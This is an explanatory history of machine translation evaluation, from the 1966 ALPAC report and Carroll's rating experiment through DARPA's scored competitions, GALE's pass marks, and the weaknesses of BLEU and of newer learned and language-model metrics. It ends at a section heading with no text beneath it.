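By 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were funding most American research on machine translation. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise them on it. The committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. The members who served to the end were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with progress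 in the field.

ALPAC saw two possible reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The research might be good science in an area that mattered to the agency, or it might promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, and it judged the work by that standard. It therefore began by asking whether the government needed more translation at all.

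The committee behind the 1966 report found that the government had no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that gave translation work to specialists working from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Another 523 translators had registered with the employment service in Washington. The committee wrote to 45 information centres that had earlier complained of too few translators, and 25 replied. Nine clearly confirmed the shortage, but seven of them blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. No intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

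### The rating experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll designed one. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) treats ease of understanding and accuracy as separate properties, since a translation can have either one without the other.

He selected 144 sentences at random, 36 from each of four passages in a Russian book on machines and thought. Each sentence had six English versions, three by people and three by computers. The raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater saw every sentence in only one of its six versions, with the sentences in random order.

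The first rating was for intelligibility. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, a 5 that the general idea became clear only after considerable study, and a 1 that it was hopeless. The second rating was for informativeness. The rater first worked out what the translation seemed to mean, then read the original or, in the undergraduates' case, a careful English version of it. A high score was bad, because it meant that the original added a great deal to what the rater had understood from the translation. A 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning.

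The undergraduates gave these average scores for intelligibility:

| Translation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, another quick version | 7.36 |
| Machine, best | 5.72 |
| Machine, second | 5.50 |
| Machine, third | 4.73 |

Every human translation had a higher average score than every machine translation, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the best machine-translated sentences scored higher than the worst human-translated ones. Informativeness scores and raters' reading times ranked the translations in the same order. The careful published translation was not significantly better than the one a translator had dictated quickly.

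This was much better evidence than the 1954 demonstration. The sentences were a random sample, the raters did not know which translations came from machines, and the method could distinguish one human translator from another. Its main weakness was that the raters read the sentences out of order, without the surrounding text that normally helps readers. Carroll expected the scale to remain useful for measuring how closely machines approached human translation as they improved.

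### Cost and speed

At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, the Air Force ran a machine translation service with 43 staff, including post-editors. It produced about 100,000 words a day. ALPAC compared it with the alternatives, using figures from a consultants' study:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, post-edited | $36 | 109 days on average |
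| Air Force staff translators | $40 | no figure |
| Outside contractors | $33 | about 75 days for a typical document |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The price given for machine translation left out overheads and equipment costs. Most of the delay came from queues, post-editing and reassembling pages with their figures and equations, so a faster computer would have made little difference.

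Unedited output was cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but readers needed longer to get through it. The committee expressed the trade-off as a formula for the money saved per 1,000 words:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of each. With a reader's time at $10 an hour, and reading times of 0.16 hours for machine output and 0.08 for human translation, this becomes

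S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × 0.08 = 13.97 − 0.80N

Machine translation is cheaper than human translation only when a document has 17 or fewer readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. If each copy had one reader, unedited machine output would have cost the agency about $126 more per 1,000 words than human translation.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that machine output takes twice as long to read, which came from Carroll's raters timing themselves on isolated sentences. The committee also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which people were only 21% slower with unedited machine translations of whole documents. That figure raises the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether the 21% refers to reading speed or reading time. It is also doubtful that 175 copies had 175 readers, since the committee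 worried elsewhere about translations that nobody read. However, comprehension in the Institutes' study was 25% to 29% lower than with human translation, and the formula does not account for misunderstanding.

### Post-editing

The committee also wanted to know whether correcting machine output was faster than translating from scratch. It sent 23 translators a passage of 1,135 Russian words to translate and a machine translation of another 765 words to correct. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. Eight translators found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one was undecided between easier and about the same.

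Individual results varied widely around the average. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Some of this difference was probably chance, because people who happen to do unusually well on one short task tend to be closer to average on the next. Even so, ALPAC reasonably concluded that post-editing wastes a good translator's skills and may help a slow one.

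In the main part of its report, the committee summed this up by saying that post-editing took as long as translation. It also quoted at length a physicist who had found the work miserable. Hutchins objects that the results were inconclusive and that the committee chose to emphasise the negative ones.

The committee was similarly selective about quality. It described the Joint Publications Research Service's translations as "superior" to the Air Force's, based on a test in which seven editors ranked five translations from each source. The service did come out ahead, but according to an appendix, the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all the editors ranked the same Air Force document last, and it was a human translator's unedited draft.

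### How much money stopped

ALPAC added up what the government had spent on machine translation research since the early 1950s:

| Agency | Total to 1965 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | $9,613,000 |
| National Science Foundation | $6,585,227 |
| Army | $1,322,000 |
| CIA | $1,314,869 |
| Navy | $971,600 |
| All agencies | $19,806,696 |

The usual figure of $20 million comes from this table, and Hutchins thinks it is too high. The total includes $59,000 for the committee itself and about $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Much of the Air Force money probably paid for developing computer equipment. He suggests that $12 million to $13 million went to machine translation research in the United States.

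The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending instead on practical work to make translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate, and on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted the government to support as a science. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding both fields. At his committee's prompting, Pierce added an estimate that computational linguistics needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, enough for four or five large centres.

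Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. He traces this through projects rather than dollar amounts, noting that work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, named only Texas, Georgetown and the CIA as examples of American institutions that still had projects.

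But the decline had started before the committee published its report. Georgetown received no more government money after 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had ended by 1964. According to ALPAC's appendix, military spending on machine translation fell from $2.4 million in the 1964 fiscal year to $1.0 million in 1965. The agencies may have been waiting for the committee's advice, or they may have been losing patience anyway. The report gave their doubts official backing, and Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

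### Was the committee right?

Hutchins's main complaint is that ALPAC considered only translation from Russian into English for American officials and scientists, who were unusually well supplied. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76% of the papers were already in English. Manufacturers with manuals to publish in several languages and governments of countries with more than one official language had different needs, which the committee did not study. The public and other scientists still took its verdict to apply to machine translation in general. Research continued in Europe and Japan while the United States fell behind.

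Hutchins also objects to the way the committee used the 1954 demonstration. ALPAC printed 11 of the old sentences next to recent output from four systems, which had all translated the same Russian article on space biology, and invited readers to notice that the older English was better. One of the newer systems had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 system was a showcase for a few selected sentences, while the later ones had to translate whatever they received. Two of the four were still experimental. His criticism is fair, but the committee was mainly challenging the expectations the demonstration had created. It acknowledged that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected" and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

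Much of the rest of the report holds up well. The three agencies had asked for advice on their own spending, and the evidence on supply, price and delay was strong for that purpose. The translations were as poor as the committee said. The committee accepted that nobody could rule out a sudden success and, unlike Bar-Hillel, did not claim that machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

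The committee was also right about computer aids for human translators. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of each document's technical terms with their German equivalents. In a small trial, translators without the list needed 66% more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

### Useful translation below the standard

ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text "without recourse to human translation or editing". It described the practical goal as English ultimately indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing. ALPAC was right that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine to that standard. But the standard excluded any system whose output needed correction, and rough translations that a reader might still prefer to nothing. Georgetown had already installed working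 systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at Euratom's laboratories in Italy, for scientists who were content with rough output.

One of the four samples that the committee printed came from Computer Concepts, a company that Peter Toma had founded after he left Georgetown in 1962. The sample left dozens of Russian words untranslated and called mice "meeth". Hutchins presumes the program was Autotran, a forerunner of Toma's later system, Systran. In 1970, four years after the report, the Air Force adopted Systran for Russian translation. The European Commission adopted it in 1976 because it had to produce a growing volume of documents in several languages (Hutchins, *Machine translation over fifty years*). Systran still made many mistakes, but users could correct its drafts or read them uncorrected for the general meaning.

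Météo took the opposite approach and produced better translations of a much narrower range of text. Researchers at the University of Montreal designed it to translate Canadian weather forecasts from English into French, and it went into service in 1976. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns, much like the chemistry sentences of 1954. But new forecasts arrive every day, so the designers could not choose the sentences in advance. Dostert had claimed after his demonstration that machine translation could do without human editing, and Hutchins notes that this turned out to be true only in highly restricted fields such as weather reports.

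Canada had to publish the same routine information in two languages every day, a need that the ALPAC committee had never looked for. Météo met that need without contradicting ALPAC's finding on general scientific text.

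## How did measured progress bring the funding back?

In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, its chairman John Pierce attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Whither Speech Recognition?* compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," Pierce wrote. He complained more specifically that the experiments often had obscure results and produced no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". He also doubted that a machine could type out ordinary speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, as Bar-Hillel had similarly argued about translation.

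Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews. Funding returned after DARPA found a way to check researchers' promises.

### The common task method

For decades DARPA had funded AI largely on trust. Laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess their grantees' work, so they judged the grantees' talks by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" and by how the other grantees reacted.

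In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition instead. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and the team whose program got the most words right on recordings it had never processed would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. This became known as the common task method. Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, lists its parts as a formal metric, a shared body of training data and an open competition (Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*).

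The method also needs somebody other than the competitors to do the scoring and keep the test data secret. The standards institute NIST has often done this job. For BOLT, a DARPA programme that followed GALE, NIST planned to keep a test set of about 200,000 words per language hidden through every phase, so that no team could tune its system to the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that machine learning researchers later put their test sets on the internet instead. The book argues that this worked, although by the standards of statistics it should not have.

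Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates which words most probably produced a given series of sounds. BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively.

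Many linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering" despite years of argument, but two rounds of scoring changed their minds. This happened even though everyone knew the score was crude, since it gave no extra weight to the words that mattered most. Liberman remembered a colleague complaining that the process was "like being in first grade again".

In their own 2020 account, as the scientific society AAAI summarises it, Liberman and Wayne credit the common task method along with aggressive numerical targets, strong multiyear funding, larger collections of text and speech, and faster computers. The competitions were therefore not the only cause of the progress that followed, but they did make it visible to funders.

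### How Candide translated

DARPA, then called ARPA, began a machine translation programme in 1991 and sponsored three projects. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics. Pangloss, from three universities, translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, mixed the two approaches and translated Japanese.

Candide's designers pretended that every French sentence had started out as an English one and had become French while passing through a noisy channel. To translate, the program had to work out the most likely original. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, express this as choosing the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

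P(f | e) × P(e)

where *f* is the French sentence. P(f | e), the translation model, is the probability that *e* would come out of the channel as *f*. P(e), the language model, is the probability that somebody would write *e* in English at all.

In the French for "The dog ate my homework", the word *devoirs* can mean homework or duties, so the translation model may allow both. In its basic form, the language model predicts each word from the two before it. If "homework" follows "ate my" more often than "duties" does in English text, "homework" gets the higher score. This is close to Weaver's 1949 proposal to look at a few words on either side, except that the program learned the frequencies from text.

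IBM trained the translation model on 2,205,733 pairs of sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations. By 1994 Candide was no longer purely statistical, because the team had added a step that converted each sentence to an intermediate form. Without this step, the program had to learn separately that *parle* means "speaks" and *parlent* means "speak".

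### What ARPA asked its judges

ARPA hired a contractor, PRC, to run the evaluations. PRC's first attempt, in 1992, had two tests. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* why they dropped both. One test aimed to compare systems that worked from different languages. Professional translators put English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back into English, and readers answered questions about the result. But a wrong answer could be due to an error in the human translation. In the other test, panels of professional translators graded the output on a government scale meant for human translators. It was hard to recruit enough experts for a week or more, and harder to get them to agree. The machines also made so many unfamiliar errors that PRC had to change the scale, which defeated the purpose of using an existing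 one.

From 1993 the judges were ordinary English speakers who did not need to know the source language. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, describe three tasks:

- **Fluency.** The judge marked each sentence from 1 to 5 for how well formed it was, without seeing a correct translation.
- **Adequacy.** The evaluators split an expert translation into fragments, mostly of 5 to 20 words. The judge marked from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the translation under test.
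- **Comprehension.** The judge answered questions about the article using only the translation under test.

Carroll had separated ease of reading from accuracy in 1966, and ARPA kept that separation. Its 1993 test used 22 articles per language and eleven judges, who made more than 12,500 judgements between them. The evaluators converted all the marks to a scale that ended at 1. For French, Candide's main rivals were Systran, the rule-based system that the Air Force had adopted in 1970, and XLT, a commercial system from the company Socatra:

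| Evaluation | System | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Candide | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| 1993 | Systran | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| January 1994 | Candide | 0.524 | 0.638 | 0.781 |
| January 1994 | XLT | 0.554 | 0.786 | 0.851 |

In 1993 Candide wrote slightly better English than Systran but conveyed less of the meaning. Its language model may explain this, since it gives higher scores to sentences that look like normal English, whether or not they translate the source correctly. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 about fluent output that hides its errors. In January 1994 Candide overtook Systran on comprehension (0.781 against 0.684), but XLT beat Candide on all three measures.

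The formula for fluency and adequacy changed between the two evaluations, which makes Candide's scores seem to fall. In 1993 the evaluators divided the average mark by 5, so the worst possible translation still scored 0.2. In 1994 they subtracted 1 from the average mark and then divided by 4, so the lowest possible score was 0. Candide's 1993 fluency score of 0.580 corresponds to an average mark of 2.9, which the 1994 formula would have turned into 0.475. Its 1994 fluency score of 0.524 was therefore an improvement, although the articles were also different.

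Judges can also become stricter. In the August 1994 evaluation, fluency appeared to drop again. The organisers had mixed some of January's translations in with the new ones, and White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, used the new marks for those old translations to correct the comparison. The corrected scores showed that the systems had improved. Without the old translations, ARPA might have concluded that its systems were getting worse.

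In August Candide did about as well as the mature commercial systems. This was impressive for a program only a few years old, since people had been extending the commercial systems' dictionaries for decades, but it did not show that the statistical approach was better. White's main conclusion from the whole series of tests was that the systems with the most training did best, whether that training was millions of sentence pairs or years of dictionary work. He questioned how much the method contributed to the high scores. ARPA had wanted to find out which new approaches were promising, but its tests mostly measured how complete each system was.

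### GALE and its pass marks

The ARPA evaluations compared systems, but GALE added pass marks and the threat of losing the contract. Its measure, which counts the changes an editor needs to give the machine's English the meaning of the reference translation, was the human-targeted translation error rate, or HTER:

HTER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions + shifts) ÷ words in the reference

Accuracy is 100% minus HTER. Moving a phrase counts as one shift, however long the phrase is and however far it moves.

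Language Log's *HTER* (2008), a post on a linguistics blog, works through an example. In the reference translation, police have arrested three employees of a haulage firm for dumping chemical waste, and nobody yet knows what the waste is. The machine translation included the words "a freight industry is still not clear what is the waste". An editor made 6 insertions, 2 deletions and 2 shifts to repair the translation. The reference has 34 words, counting punctuation marks, so HTER is 10 ÷ 34, or 29.4%, and accuracy is 70.6%. The editor left "officers of a freight industry" where the reference has "employees of a haulage firm", because the job was to fix the meaning, not to match the wording.

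In the first year the BBN team reached 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese text, against a target of 75% (Bergstein, 2006, *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*). The teams worked partly on the honour system, because they received the test material in June and handed in their translations later. Four more edits per thousand words would have put BBN below the target in both languages.

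DARPA then stopped letting teams pass on their average. Suppose a system translates ten documents of equal length, eight with 88% accuracy and two with 50%. The average is 80.4%, which passes a target of 80%, but an analyst who needs one of the two bad documents gets little from it. Under the second-phase rule, at least 90% of the material had to reach the target, so this system would fail. By the third year the rule had changed again, as Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reported. The targets that these accounts give are:

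| Stage | Material | Target accuracy | Share that had to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Arabic and Chinese text | 75% | none; the average counted |
| Year 1 | Arabic and Chinese speech | 65% | none; the average counted |
| Phase 2 | Arabic newswire | 80% | 90% |
| Phase 2 | Chinese newswire | 75% | 90% |
| Year 3 | Arabic speech | 85% | 85% |
| Year 3 | Mandarin speech | 80% | 80% |

The targets for Chinese were lower, but the teams still fell further short of them. In 2008 DARPA's researchers held a panel discussion on what to do about it.

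DARPA called its targets "Go/No-Go," but missing one did not necessarily end a team's work. Makhoul (2010), in *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III*, reports that in the third phase the BBN team passed all four Arabic translation targets but only one of the four Chinese targets, the one for web text, though it came close on the other three. BBN had the best results of any team in both languages, so holding strictly to the Chinese targets would have left DARPA with nobody to fund. BBN studied the documents that had failed and planned to concentrate on Chinese in the fourth phase.

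Makhoul adds that human translators were also less accurate from Chinese than from Arabic, so a pass mark of 80% is harder to reach from Chinese. DARPA had set its marks before anyone knew how much harder, and its final goal of 90% to 95% may have been beyond many human translators. A funder that discovers this halfway through has good reason to be flexible, but teams that expect flexibility have less reason to take the next deadline seriously. DARPA may have made its rule stricter after the first year to avoid that.

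### Tests of use

HTER measures how much editing a translation needs, but a reader may care more about whether the translation answers a question. If a program drops the word "not" from a 34-word passage and reverses its meaning, the repair takes only one edit and accuracy is still 97%. A reader may still learn what happened from a clumsy translation that needs dozens of edits.

The American military tests its staff's foreign language skills with the Defense Language Proficiency Test, which uses levels from a government scale of 0 to 5. Olive described a version for machine translation, called DLPT*. English speakers read a machine translation of an Arabic text and answer questions about it, and their answers determine the machine's score. News reports were at level 2 and editorials at level 3.

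One level 2 text concerned Sabreen, a retired Egyptian actress whom security forces had stopped from flying to Saudi Arabia. Readers had to say why her travel plans had changed and how she was related to another actress, who was her husband's cousin. They were also asked why she had retired. The correct answer was that the text did not give a reason, so readers who guessed one would get it wrong. At level 3, they had to explain why an editorial writer thought a minister's remarks were dangerous for the Iraqi government.

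On a comprehension test, the machine gets credit for whatever readers infer. Olive listed this as a feature, and he considered HTER the better measure of quality once accuracy reached 90% to 95%. At that level, readers can presumably work out most answers despite the remaining errors, so the test would no longer distinguish good systems from very good ones.

Fluency and comprehension tests can give quite different impressions of weaker systems. In ARPA's 1993 evaluation, Systran scored only 0.540 for fluency, but readers of its output answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly. Readers of raw output from SPANAM, the Pan American Health Organization's Spanish system, scored 0.854 on comprehension, higher even than the 0.833 scored by readers of Pangloss output that people had corrected.

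GALE also tested how useful the systems were with a task called distillation. The machine searched documents in three languages for answers to requests such as "Describe attacks in Kuwait". The evaluators subtracted the number of irrelevant facts it returned from the number of relevant ones, then divided by the number of facts a person had found. If a person found 20 facts and the machine returned 14 relevant and 4 irrelevant ones, it would score (14 − 4) ÷ 20, or 50%, which was the target for the first year.

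American forces were using machine translation before it met GALE's targets. Olive called the translations available before GALE good enough for "triage", although they were well below the first-year target. In May 2005 US Central Command was using a system that handled 5,000 Arabic documents a week, and staff sent only 300 of them to human translators. Olive was promoting the technology, and his figures do not include how many important documents the staff overlooked. Still, the translations were useful for deciding what a person should read, which needs much less accuracy than replacing the translator.

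### What the scores gained and what they narrowed

By GALE's third year, translation was attracting large sums again. Speech Technology reported that BBN was awarded $13 million for Arabic and another $5 million for Mandarin. ALPAC had counted less than $20 million for all American projects up to 1965, though that would be several times more in 2008 dollars. Measurement was only part of the reason, since after 2001 the military badly wanted to know what people were saying in Arabic, just as it had wanted to read Russian in the 1950s. But the agencies in the 1950s had paid for more than a decade before anyone compared the systems properly. With GALE, DARPA measured each team's progress every year, which was a better basis for trust than a staged demonstration or a nervous speaker. Because it could see the improvement, it could continue the programme even when teams missed some targets.

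Koch and Peterson think the competitions also narrowed research. When only the highest score counts as progress, a scientist's safest choice is to make a small change to the winning method. They analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 and found that work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed flat. In their view, the field gave up methods that were easier to explain or needed less data and electricity.

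The history of AI research suggests that competitions alone do not narrow the range of methods. During the 1990s and 2000s, AI researchers competed on benchmarks and still developed several different families of methods. Journals also asked for other kinds of evidence, such as graphs of how much training data a method needed, and no method was far ahead on accuracy. The range narrowed when large datasets and fast graphics processors gave neural networks a lead that other methods could not match. Some of this narrowing was intended, since the competitions were meant to make people abandon losing methods. Nobody knows what the abandoned methods would have achieved with the same money.

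The ARPA translation tests show a drawback of measurement more directly. At first, the teams also submitted translations that a person had produced with the program's help. White and colleagues found that these scores depended on the person's skill and the screen design, and nobody could isolate the translation method's contribution. In August 1994 ARPA dropped them and scored only fully automatic output. This made the comparison fairer, but the evaluators thought that no system then in development was likely to be used without substantial human help.

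## What does an automatic translation score measure, and when does it mislead?

The ARPA tests and GALE relied on people to read and mark translations. That suits a yearly evaluation, but a researcher who changes a program every day needs results the same day. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that human evaluation can take months and that the work must be repeated for each new system. It proposed a score that a computer could calculate quickly and cheaply for any language.

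### How BLEU works

To calculate BLEU, a program splits the machine translation into single words and sequences of two, three and four words, and checks which of them also occur in a human reference translation. For each length n, the precision is

p_n = matching n-word sequences ÷ all n-word sequences in the machine translation

The program clips the number of matches, so a sequence counts no more often than it occurs in the reference. Suppose a faulty system prints only "the", seven times, and the reference contains "the" twice. Every word matches, so p₁ would be 7/7 without clipping, but clipping reduces it to 2/7.

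A system could also get high precision by translating only the few words it is sure of. The brevity penalty, BP, discourages this. If c is the length of the machine translation and r the length of the reference,

BP = 1 when c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r

The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

It runs from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100.

The example uses the reference translation "The drug did not improve the patient's symptoms". To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses only single words and word pairs, so the score is BP × √(p₁ × p₂).

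| Machine translation | Words matched | Pairs matched | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did improve the patient's symptoms | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| The medicine failed to relieve the patient's complaints | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 0.23 |

A doctor reading the translation that scores 0.79 would believe the opposite of the truth, because it leaves out "not". It loses points only for the unmatched pair "did improve" and, slightly, for being one word short. The accurate translation gets credit only for "the" (twice), "patient's" and the pair "the patient's". When the score counts all four sequence lengths, the gap widens to 0.52 against 0, because the accurate translation shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The human editors who calculated HTER for GALE would have ranked the two correctly, since they would have inserted "not" in the first and left the second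 unchanged.

More references help, because a match with any of them counts. Adding the reference "The medicine did not relieve the patient's symptoms" raises the accurate translation's score from 0.23 to 0.52, but the false one still scores 0.79.

BLEU also largely ignores the order of the matching phrases. "Improve the patient's symptoms the drug did" has as many matching words and word pairs as the false translation, so it also scores 0.79.

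These examples are a harsher test than normal use, because researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches from all the sentences before they divide. Every system loses points for harmless synonyms, and over thousands of sentences those losses may be about the same for each. If so, the system with more matches is probably the better one. This reasoning fails if one system rewords more freely than another, or makes a kind of error that barely affects the number of matches.

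### From adoption to "Stop Using BLEU"

Papineni and colleagues reported that BLEU correlated highly with human judgements. DARPA had NIST build a scoring program based on BLEU, which became the main measure for TIDES, a DARPA language research programme. Researchers could now score one idea after another without hiring a judge, and anyone with the same reference translations could repeat the test.

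Doubts about BLEU soon followed. The blog post *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* cites a 2003 study that found good agreement with human evaluation only in particular settings. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) argued that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. The drug example illustrates both points. Deleting "not" from a correct translation lowers its score somewhat but leaves it far above the score of an accurate paraphrase, so replacing the paraphrase with the false sentence would raise the score.

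Callison-Burch and colleagues gave two examples in which BLEU disagreed with human judges. They also worried about its effect on research, because scientists had been dropping promising ideas that did not raise the score. Researchers still kept using BLEU for many years. In 2022 the organisers of WMT's annual comparison of metrics subtitled their report "Stop Using BLEU" and recommended neural metrics, which they considered better and more robust.

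### Metrics that learn from human judges

COMET-22, a widely used learned metric, converts the source text, the machine translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates a score from them. Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations, mostly from WMT's 2017 to 2019 tests. Unlike BLEU, such a model can treat "medicine" as a good match for "drug". A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

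Researchers can also use a general language model as the judge. They give it instructions like those for human annotators, and it marks errors and assigns a score without special training. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that such judges have trouble with minor errors and with text in the wrong language or regional variety.

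Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared four models with professional annotators on WMT texts from 2023. They used F1, which combines the share of real errors a judge finds with the share of its marks that are correct. On major errors, the annotators scored 45 out of 100 against one another, and the models scored 31 to 43 against the annotators. On minor errors, the annotators scored 33 and the models 12 to 17. The models' weakness on minor errors matters more as translation improves, because the best systems increasingly differ only in their minor errors.

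The instructions make a large difference too. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 27 to 39 depending on the instructions it was given. The best set-up combined three models and reached 52, while an expert compared with the other experts reached 45.5 and cost about twenty times as much. The experts were still better at choosing the better of two translations overall, with 75% against 69%.

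Popov and colleagues also found that WMT's own human annotations covered only 12% of the errors their experts had marked. Averaging over hundreds of passages cancels some of that noise, so a human ranking of systems can be reliable even when individual annotations aren't. But when a metric's score for a single sentence differs from a WMT annotator's, the metric's score may well be right.

A metric's results can be impossible to interpret without human judgements. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking in which human-corrected machine translation came out best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or the metric may be biased towards a certain kind of text. Its developers could not tell which, and left the question to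 WMT's official evaluation.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

Kim and colleagues built the REBEAL benchmark to measure how much errors in the reference distort a metric's scores. They took 705 English passages with human-corrected reference translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each reference in seven ways. They then scored the same machine translation against both the clean reference and the damaged one.

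The violation rate is the share of passages for which the damaged reference produces the higher score. It should be close to zero. The table gives the rates for chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts sequences of characters, and for two strong learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Fragments of the source left untranslated | 1% | 1% | 1% |
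| Whole passage in another language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring passage in place of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negative | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Swapped names caused problems for every family of metric. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, had a violation rate of 95%, and UniTE, another learned metric, had 65%. The learned metrics did worst when the fewest names were wrong. XCOMET's violation rate was 38% in those passages and 9% in the passages with the most changed names. Real references look more like the passages with few wrong names, since 87% of the passages in which WMT annotators marked a wrong name had just one.

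The chrF figure is questionable. If a translation has the right name and the reference is changed to a different one, the two share fewer characters, so the score should fall. Instead it rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. The example that Kim and colleagues print suggests a reason. The English sentence, which contains no name, says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The damaged German reference contains the surname "Weber", but the rest of the sentence is also reworded and shorter. If the procedure reworded many references like this, part of the effect is unrelated to names, and the rates for the learned metrics may also be wrong.

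Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of naturally occurring errors in references. WMT's 2024 English–German data include two human references, so they scored one as if it were a machine translation and used the other as the reference. Annotators had found no errors in the scored translation for any of the 288 passages. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the reference was also error-free and 52.2 where the reference had errors. Some of the difference may be due to the passages with flawed references being harder to translate, because COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores on those passages.

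Swapped names can also change which system appears better. Among the 36 possible pairs of nine translation systems, they reversed the order of up to eight pairs under chrF and up to three under XCOMET and MetricX. These figures come from the same altered references and need the same caution.

The result for wrong languages is easier to trust because the damage is just the replacement of the whole reference. A multilingual model learns to represent a sentence in much the same way in any language. That helps it compare an English source with a German translation, but also makes it less likely to penalize Spanish where there should be German. The machine translations that metrics scored at WMT in 2025 included some in the wrong language.

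### Training a system on its own examiner

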